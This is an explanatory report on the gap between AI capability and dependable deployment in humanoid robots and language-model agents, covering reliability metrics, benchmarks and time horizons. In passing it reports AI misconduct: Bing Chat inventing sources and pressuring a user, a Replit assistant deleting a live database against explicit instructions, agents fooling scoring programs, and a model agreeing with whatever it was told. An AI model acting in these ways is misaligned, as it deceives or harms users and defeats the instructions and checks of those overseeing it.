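# AI hype and deployed reliability: how far today's robots and language models are from dependable work

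## What is disputed, and the systems it concerns

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can often do a task in a demonstration or test some time before anyone can depend on them to do it daily. Researchers, robot makers and investors disagree about how wide that gap is and how quickly it is closing. The dispute concerns language models, programs that produce text and computer code, and robots, especially humanoid robots, which have a roughly human upper body and arms and move on legs or wheels.

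The gap is easiest to see in robots. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in the summer of 2026, they competed in sports from high jump to table tennis. In a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, a humanoid model called Digit lifts containers onto a conveyor belt. Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 containers there since 2024, by the count of GXO, the logistics company that deployed them, according to El Financiero's *Los robots pueden pegar a la ventaja manufacturera de México* (2026). Few humanoids do paid work. The research firm Counterpoint counted a little over 22,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. More than 60% went to entertainment, research or data collection, and 13%, or about 2,900 machines, went to manufacturing. An Economist report that the Hindustan Times carried in late November 2026 gives much of the reason: it is far easier to make a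 robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years.

In a demonstration, a system performs a task under conditions its maker chose. Deployment is regular use by customers or staff, for real work, under conditions the maker does not control. Digit's job in Georgia is a deployment, but a narrow one because it involves a single task.

### Three claims

Sceptics about language models think that scaling them will not produce general intelligence. Scaling means adding training computation, data and parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) while keeping the basic method the same. General intelligence, or AGI, usually means the ability to do nearly any intellectual task as well as a capable person, but definitions differ, and some disputes about AGI are really about the definition. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the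 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces the sceptics' view to his own 2022 critique of language models and interprets later remarks by the heads of AI companies as conceding it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also think that scale alone will fall short.

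LeCun and Sutskever accept that language models could get much better, but they are looking for a further idea. Marcus, by contrast, thinks the returns to scaling have already begun to diminish. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* presents his view alongside the estimate of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the field is "70 to 80% there". Transformer's writer considered the doubters' arguments and found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

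Some sceptics claim that robots cost too much to keep running because they break down and people must watch, rescue and repair them. Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992 and sold thousands of them, is the best placed of those who hold a similar view. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in real use to "remain pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects the intervention rate, meaning how often a person must step in, to determine whether driverless taxis make money. *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, by Jacobs, reports an interview with Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. Kelkar said that of every $100 a company spends on deploying robots, only about $20 buys the machine, and the rest goes on systems that protect people from it. That figure covers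 installation, not repair, though people in this dispute tend to conflate the two costs.

Brooks disputes the promise of a walking, general-purpose humanoid within a few years. He does not think robots are inherently flimsy. One of his company's Sawyer robots had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of nonstop use, when the Oregon factory using it shut it down in late 2025.

Others disagree with both groups and claim that reliable systems are closer than critics assume. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a strong version of this claim about work done on computers. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on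 AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI. The forecast concerns dependability as well as skill, because a company with no human researchers would have few people to catch the system's mistakes.

Yao Maoqing of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot told Koetsier, in *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Says Tipping Point Is Near*, that humanoids are moving out of the demonstration phase and into industry. Xiaomi reports that its factory humanoid's success rate at feeding nuts to a car production line rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% four months later, compared with about 99% for people. Xiaomi has robots to sell, and *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (Chip.pl, 2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows how it counted attempts or how often a person had to help.

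The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not fit neatly into any of these camps. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI methods may improve quickly but argue that the economy will still take decades to absorb them.

A person can hold several of these views at once. For example, someone can doubt that language models will ever become general intelligence and still expect them to handle most office work dependably in three years. An AI that does superb research in 2027 would not by itself make a robot's wrist last a winter in a warehouse, but it might help indirectly. An Economist leader, published in Spanish as Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), suggests that advanced AI could soon help engineers develop better robots.

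### How a language model learns, and how it becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights, which a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After pretraining on much of the internet and many digitised books, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

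Brooks bases much of his case on the fact that plausible text can be false. He writes that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer. When he asked ChatGPT for help with some low-level Apple programming, it gave him detailed instructions for functions that did not exist.

His description fits pretraining better than the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model tries things and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward. At first the rewards came mostly from people, who marked the answers they preferred. Increasingly they come from tasks with answers that a program can check, such as code that must run correctly or a mathematical proof that must hold. Transformer's article credits training on such tasks with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. A model trained this way has been trained to give correct answers, at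 least on tasks for which someone could write a checker.

This also confuses the dispute about scaling. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. Someone who says that "scaling" has failed may mean only that bigger pretraining is no longer the main source of progress, and most people on the other side could accept that.

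Developers freeze a language model's weights when training ends. The released model can read files, notes and the conversation so far, but its mistakes don't change its weights. A new employee keeps learning from mistakes on the job, and people often raise this difference in arguments about reliability.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps to finish a task. The model writes a request, say to search the web, open a file or run some code. An ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. Bengio and colleagues describe the ability this requires as planning, using tools and working autonomously toward goals over extended periods. An early mistake can spoil many later steps, so reliability matters more for agents than for chatbots. Brooks thinks the useful engineering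 now lies in mechanisms that "box in" a model, and that further training will not necessarily help. He says such mechanisms have brought real progress in coding assistants.

### How engineers teach a robot

The oldest method is to program each movement. According to Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*, car makers have used robots of this kind for decades, mostly powerful single arms fixed in one place, to weld body frames or put adhesive on door panels. These arms repeat the same movements every time, and the simplest do so even when the part is out of place.

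In teleoperation, or remote control, a trainer wears a headset that shows the robot's view and moves its arms with handheld controllers, and a neural network learns from the recording. Reuters reporters visited a centre in southern China where a dozen trainers guide humanoids through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice may get one in 300, according to their story, published in Khaleej Times as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). This data is slow to gather because a person and a working robot must both be present in real time.

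In simulation, a robot can repeat a movement countless times in seconds, and the only expense is computing. The method works best where the simulation closely matches the real world, and a dance routine on a flat floor is about as close a match as robotics offers. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the result the "blind gymnast" problem, in which the robot performs its routine as if blindfolded and falls when it meets a kerb, a wall or a small child.

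Engineers can scatter random obstacles through the simulation, or train robots on "world models", which generate a whole scene as interactive video. But world models do poorly on situations outside their own training data, so people still have to collect data from the real world. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors while they work. A robot that dances and a robot that sorts crates may therefore have learned in different ways, so dancing is weak evidence of how well robots can sort crates.

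Language models have recently been used to control robots too. The Economist reports that OpenAI's model Astra, which was not designed to control machines, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when given a robotic arm and a video feed. This is a striking result for the optimists, but a demonstration doesn't show that the model can do such work dependably.

### Benchmarks and hype

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, so anyone can compare one system with another or with last year's version. FrontierMath, for example, consists of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. The great advantage of a benchmark over a demonstration is that it counts failures, whereas a stage show or video may include only the attempt that worked. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes this as a contrast between peak performance and repeatability,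 and adds that some robots shown as autonomous have had people helping them. Brooks went further in January 2026, writing that every in-person demonstration of humanoids handling objects had a person at the controls.

A good test score does not settle how well a system will do at work. Bengio and colleagues, who take AI progress very seriously, grant that real problems are more varied than test questions and that developers sometimes tune models to the tests. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus go further and argue that high scores are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. The claim about work is hard to deny, but the claim about general intelligence depends on how one defines the term.

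Hype is public expectation that exceeds delivered performance, which may still be good or improving. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that orders for the Walker S2 humanoid were accelerating even though UBTech, its Chinese maker, puts its productivity at 30 to 50% of a human worker's. Some buyers are paying for what they expect the next version to do.

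The human shape probably makes this worse. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that people who see a humanoid dance or run unconsciously assume it has other skills, such as climbing and throwing, which it may not have. More generally, Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they infer the speed of one from the speed of another.

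### What the systems can do in December 2026

The dispute now concerns systems more capable than the chatbots of 2023. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model, and released it as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts that the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. AI also speeds up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated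 that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Mathematics suits these systems better than most work does, because a checker rejects every faulty proof. A model can fail many times, using some extra computing, and still end up with a theorem. No such checker exists for a wedding plan. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. More intelligence also doesn't always make a tool more useful. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be cleverer than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using a competitor's model for most purposes.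 That is one reviewer's impression, but he reviews nearly every major release.

Robots are further behind. The Economist's otherwise optimistic leader *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* says they "still struggle to fold a bedsheet". In one Chinese car-parts workshop, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids have loaded parts for a year with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They take 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

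## The difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably

The Kuavo humanoids in the Chinese car-parts workshop load parts successfully more than 98% of the time. At 40 seconds per cycle, one robot makes 90 attempts an hour, so a failure rate of 2% would mean almost two failures an hour and about 14 in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of failure. The factory loses only a few seconds if the robot drops a part and picks it up again, but somebody has to stay near the robot all day if its failures jam the line.

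A system's capability is what it can do at least some of the time. Its reliability is how consistently it succeeds at those tasks, including under changed conditions, and whether its failures are foreseeable and limited in harm. A system can have much of one and little of the other. A pocket calculator can do very little but almost never gets it wrong, while a language model that proves a hard theorem on one attempt in fifty is extremely capable but quite unreliable.

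Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability, which is the chance that a system will do its job without failure over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition is hard to apply to agents, because it requires someone to specify what counts as a failure, what demands the system will meet, and what conditions it will work in. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear whether it failed. Its users can ask it for almost anything, and its conditions change whenever someone updates a website or database that it depends on. The researchers therefore measure how agents behave, and they present their measurements as a first step towards a formal definition.

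### Nines, and errors over many steps

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each added nine removes nine out of every ten remaining failures, so going from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures by the same proportion as going from 90% to 99%, even though the percentage rises much less. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or nine nines for each hour.

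How many nines of reliability a job needs depends partly on how many steps it has. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the whole task. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
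| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails almost two out of three 100-step jobs. Each extra nine in the per-step success rate lets an agent do a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 693. This is one reason researchers also measure agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can finish at a stated success rate.

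Sceptics like to cite the formula, and its arithmetic is correct. But real work often breaks its assumptions, mostly in ways that help the agent.

Errors tend to cluster. An agent might get 99% of its steps right on average but make all its mistakes in the 1% of tasks where it misread the instructions at the start. It would then finish 99% of its hundred-step tasks, while a formula that assumes independent errors would predict 37% (0.99^100).

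An agent, or a program that checks its work, can also catch and fix errors. If it fixes nine in ten, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This works well in software because a failed test shows that something broke and the programmer can usually undo the change, whereas a payment to the wrong account is harder to reverse.

The formula sometimes overestimates reliability because it treats p as constant. An agent works from its own notes and earlier results, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that small inaccuracies in these can grow into quite different behaviour later. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 became unstable in long conversations. It invented sources, turned hostile, and in one widely published exchange tried to convince a user to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by capping the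 length of conversations. A step success rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones.

So p^n is a baseline, and only testing can show how far a given agent departs from it. The simplest test is to give the agent the same task several times.

### At least once, and every time

Testers who repeat a task k times can report two quite different numbers. One is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of the k tries, which researchers write as pass@k. The other is the share that it solves in all k tries, or pass^k. If an agent has the same probability p of solving each task, and its tries are independent, then:

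- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 99.97% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of solving it all five times. The at-least-once rate mostly measures capability, while the every-time rate also reflects consistency.

Real agents are more likely to succeed at some tasks than others. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, such as reading a version number in one program and then setting a reminder in another. A script checks the computer afterwards and scores the result. The best set-up, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the OpenClaw framework, solved 73.7% of the tasks on the first try. Over four tries, it solved 85.2% at least once and 58.6% all four times.

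If the agent had had a 73.7% chance of success on every task, it would have solved 99.5% of tasks at least once in four tries and 29.5% all four times. It actually solved 85.2% at least once and 58.6% every time, because tasks differ in difficulty. It never solved 14.8%, and had mixed results on only about a quarter, though more tries would no doubt have produced mixed results on some of the others. This is better for an employer than the formulas suggest, because someone who knew which tasks the agent always solves could hand over only those. The agent's average score doesn't identify them, however.

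Asking again doesn't help with tasks an agent always fails. *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a Washington State University study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether the research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers. In mid-2025 the version they used, GPT-5 mini, was right 80% of the time and gave the right answer all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses. Independent guesses with 80% accuracy would have been right all ten times for only 11% of them, so much of the error was repeated across attempts. The model correctly rejected only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research did not support, apparently because it tended to agree with whatever statement it received. GPT-5 mini was a small model and is now an old one, so these percentages don't describe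 current systems, but the study does show that an agent can be consistently wrong.

The clearest figures for current models come from Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. It has 544 elementary questions in text and images, covering 20 basic abilities, and checks whether a model answers a question and slight variations of it correctly every time, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct answer was enough, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. When every answer had to be correct, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

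A child could answer these questions, and the models clearly can too, yet the best model still makes at least one mistake in about one group of questions in thirteen. This is a clear case of capability without full reliability. The gap does not look permanent, because Google also reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release. Even a high score wouldn't show much about how dependable a model is at work. Rojas notes that easy questions are a narrow slice of what people ask chatbots, and that scores shift with how much computing a model uses for each answer.

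The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether a good attempt can be identified. A mathematician with a proof checker can use the at-least-once rate, but someone who lets an agent answer customers overnight needs something much closer to the every-time rate. In some kinds of work, retries and voting can turn a high at-least-once rate into a high every-time rate, as a later section discusses.

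### Twelve measurements of an agent

Consistency is only part of reliability. The most thorough attempt to measure the rest is a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the essay on AI as a normal technology, so they already had a view about how quickly AI will spread.

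The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other dangerous industries define reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measurements that a program can compute from an agent's records. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
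| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool names, divided by normal accuracy |
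| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

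To calculate outcome consistency, the researchers score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8, so its score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04, and one that succeeds in all five or in none scores 1.

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36 because an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score, 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². The score also measures agreement between runs. If someone picks one of the five runs at random, and then picks again from all five, the two results match with probability 0.8² +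 0.2² = 0.68. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives 0.36. With only five runs the score is slightly generous, since an agent that really did flip a coin would average 0.2.

The formula is designed to separate consistency from accuracy. If two agents both succeed 60% of the time, they can still differ widely in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others has a consistency of 1, while one that solves each task in three out of five runs scores 0.04. An employer could build a workable process around the first agent by keeping it away from the tasks it cannot do, but would struggle with the second. Consistency isn't always desirable, though. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor one.

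The predictability metrics concern confidence. After each task, the experimenters asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it was of its answer. Calibration compares these ratings with results. About 80% of the tasks an agent rates at 80% should turn out right. The paper illustrates the harm of poor calibration with a hypothetical software team that automatically blocks any change in which an agent is more than 85% sure it has found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it is 90% sure, the team will block a lot of good work.

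A well-calibrated agent may still give users no way to tell which answers to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time and rates every answer at 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help separate good answers from bad. Discrimination measures how well ratings do this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, where one half is chance. The Brier score takes the squared gap between rating and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages it over tasks, and subtracts the average from 1. The agent that always gives 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that gave 95% to its successes and 30% to its failures would score 0.97.

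The researchers score safety by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the product from 1. They leave safety out of the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did something catastrophic the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

### The experiments and what they found

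The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench (tau-bench). People typically get more than 90% of the 165 GAIA questions right, but an agent has to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps to answer them. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, with a program playing the customer. The agent can change bookings and issue refunds, and it passes if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

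Every agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the experimenters set the randomness of its output to zero, so any remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. For the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitate real people, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. Another test changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. In the fault test, a program caused faults in 20% of the agent's tool calls, mostly timeouts and server errors. GPT-4o also read the records and marked rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity.

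The main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

Agents were weakest on consistency. They often failed at tasks they had solved in other runs, and even the newest models didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action in each run but took them in a different order. Their costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task.

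Nearly all the models coped well with broken tools and rearranged data, but several lost accuracy when someone merely reworded the question. This happened mostly on GAIA. In customer service, a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few possible actions, but on the open web it can send the agent on a completely different search.

Calibration, or how well models estimate their overall success rate, clearly improved, above all in Anthropic's Claude models. On τ-bench, though, all the agents were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved, modestly. Discrimination, or how well models identify the particular tasks they will fail, improved on τ-bench but hardly changed on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

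Safety also improved. The most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### How far the findings hold

The study has limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and 26 customer service tasks are very few. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so the study used only the remaining 26. Accuracy was higher on these tasks than on the full set, and predictability and safety were better for almost every agent, because an agent that confidently gets a task right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys don't explain why agents give different results on different days.

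Each benchmark also used only one agent set-up, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. MacAgentBench suggests that the set-up can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks with the OpenClaw set-up and 39.2% when it had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Most of the advantage came from a library of ready-made recipes for common chores. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw did worse than the plain set-up for most models. A company that writes good recipes for its own chores might get much better results than a general benchmark suggests, as long as the chores don't change.

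The headline result is weaker than it looks, partly because of how robustness was scored. Agents were already close to the maximum on the fault and environment metrics, which make up two ninths of the overall score, so that part had little room to grow. The fault test also seems to have been easy. In the published pseudocode, the program that causes a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so all three retries fail only about one time in ten. If the experiments ran this way, agents met an actual error on roughly 2% of calls.

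The consistency formula gives an agent that always fails a score of 1, so a model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it three times in five drops from 1 to 0.04. Getting better can therefore lower the score, at least for a while. This probably explains some of the surprising consistency of smaller models and some of the slow progress of larger ones. It can't explain all of it, because inconsistency persists on easy tasks that nearly every leading model can do, such as those in Humanity's First Exam.

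Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability as long as models make mistakes, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and only one of them may be safe to use. They accept the objection that a model with 100% accuracy would not need a separate measure, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could be fully confident every time without being wrong. But current models are nowhere near that accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

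That reply is convincing about benchmarks but less so about jobs, because an airline's refund policy does not get harder every year as models improve. Rising capability might eventually make models reliable at a fixed job, and the moderate gains on τ-bench fit that idea. It is unclear how much of the work people want done resembles a refund desk, and how much is more like GAIA, where the web keeps changing and no two requests are alike. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether reliability emerges with scale. They say their results suggest that scaling alone is not enough, and that studies separating the effects of model size, training data and set-up have yet to be done.

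Later evidence mostly agrees with theirs. *New Paper*, the post announcing an earlier version of the study with 14 models, described nearly two years of reliability gains as modest, and the published version with 15 models reached much the same conclusion. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's online dashboard, still listed the same findings in late November 2026. These sources all report the same study, so they don't independently confirm its findings, and none of its models is newer than May 2026.

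*ShellBench* (2026), a November benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, is more independent and more recent. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the software companies Hugging Face and Red Hat, and other organisations built it. It tests agents in a realistic mess of emails, calendars, receipts, outdated files and phishing attempts. Two people checked the environment and two senior reviewers checked the finished task, which ought to reduce the kind of errors that spoiled half of τ-bench. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

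ShellBench tested models in several set-ups, and the winner depended on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a framework called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's own framework, Claude Code. One Meta model scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of framework, but the framework mattered more for stronger models. So a model has a separate reliability for each combination of task, set-up and conditions, rather than a single one that a buyer could look up. This is roughly what one would expect from the engineers' old definition.

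### Assisting a person and replacing one

How much reliability an agent needs depends on what happens to its output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person, who reviews the work before it takes effect, and agents that replace a person, so that their output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful when someone reviews its work but terrible as a replacement. A programmer can delete a coding assistant's bad suggestion, which helps explain why these assistants spread widely while they were still making many mistakes.

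A customer asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling to a family funeral. It replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a refund afterwards. No employee reviewed the answer before he relied on it. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow such refunds. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages.

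Confidence ratings could in principle let a company check only some of an agent's work. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 900 right, and the company has staff to check 200 of them. If the agent always gave its mistakes the lowest ratings, staff could check the 200 lowest-rated requests and catch all 100 errors. If the ratings were unrelated to accuracy, checking 200 requests would catch about 20 errors, and the other 80 would reach customers. On τ-bench, most models were close to the second case. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could improve their results even modestly by setting aside the tasks they were least sure of. This is rather discouraging, because customer service is one of the jobs companies most want to automate.

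This may be a limit of the method as much as of the models. The experimenters relied on the agent's reports about itself, because ordinary users of commercial models cannot inspect how the models work internally. A separate program that judged the agent's work might do better, but it would cost more to run.

Human review also has limits. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the assistant saves no time. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people that Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, a category that included the burden of checking. People also tend to trust fluent text too much, and a reviewer who looks only at the final result may miss errors made along the way. In ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. Across all attempts, the rate was 15.7%. In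 one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time, and in another they failed to account for a child who needed picking up from school 79.5% of the time.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adopts the four dimensions of Rabanser and colleagues and adds two for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. These are recoverability, roughly how well a system gets back on track after an error, and governability, roughly how well people can keep control of it. Recoverability seems an important omission from the original twelve metrics, because an agent that can repair its errors is much more likely to finish a long task. The review also stresses that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an average reveals little about the worst cases. In one catastrophic case, an AI assistant from the software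 company Replit deleted a live company database despite explicit instructions not to.

Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. They argue that a less accurate agent whose failures are all harmless may be strongly preferable to a more capable one whose rare failures cannot be undone.

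## How long a task language-model agents can finish, in tests and at work

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publishes the best-known measurement of AI agents, a chart of the longest software tasks each new model can finish, with length measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. The chart has influenced forecasts, news coverage and politics, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on the tasks their own staff hand to agents, and these look far less impressive than METR's.

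### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and expanded its set to 228 tasks in early 2026. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each comes with complete instructions and a program that checks whether the result is right.

To measure how long a task is, METR times professionals it hires, who have about five years' experience on average. It typically has around four of them attempt each task and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate.

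Agents then attempt each of the same tasks six times. Staff look for runs in which the agent fooled the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them. How long the agent takes does not matter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the logarithm of human time. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

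- log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which the odds are even, is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(log 4/β).

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

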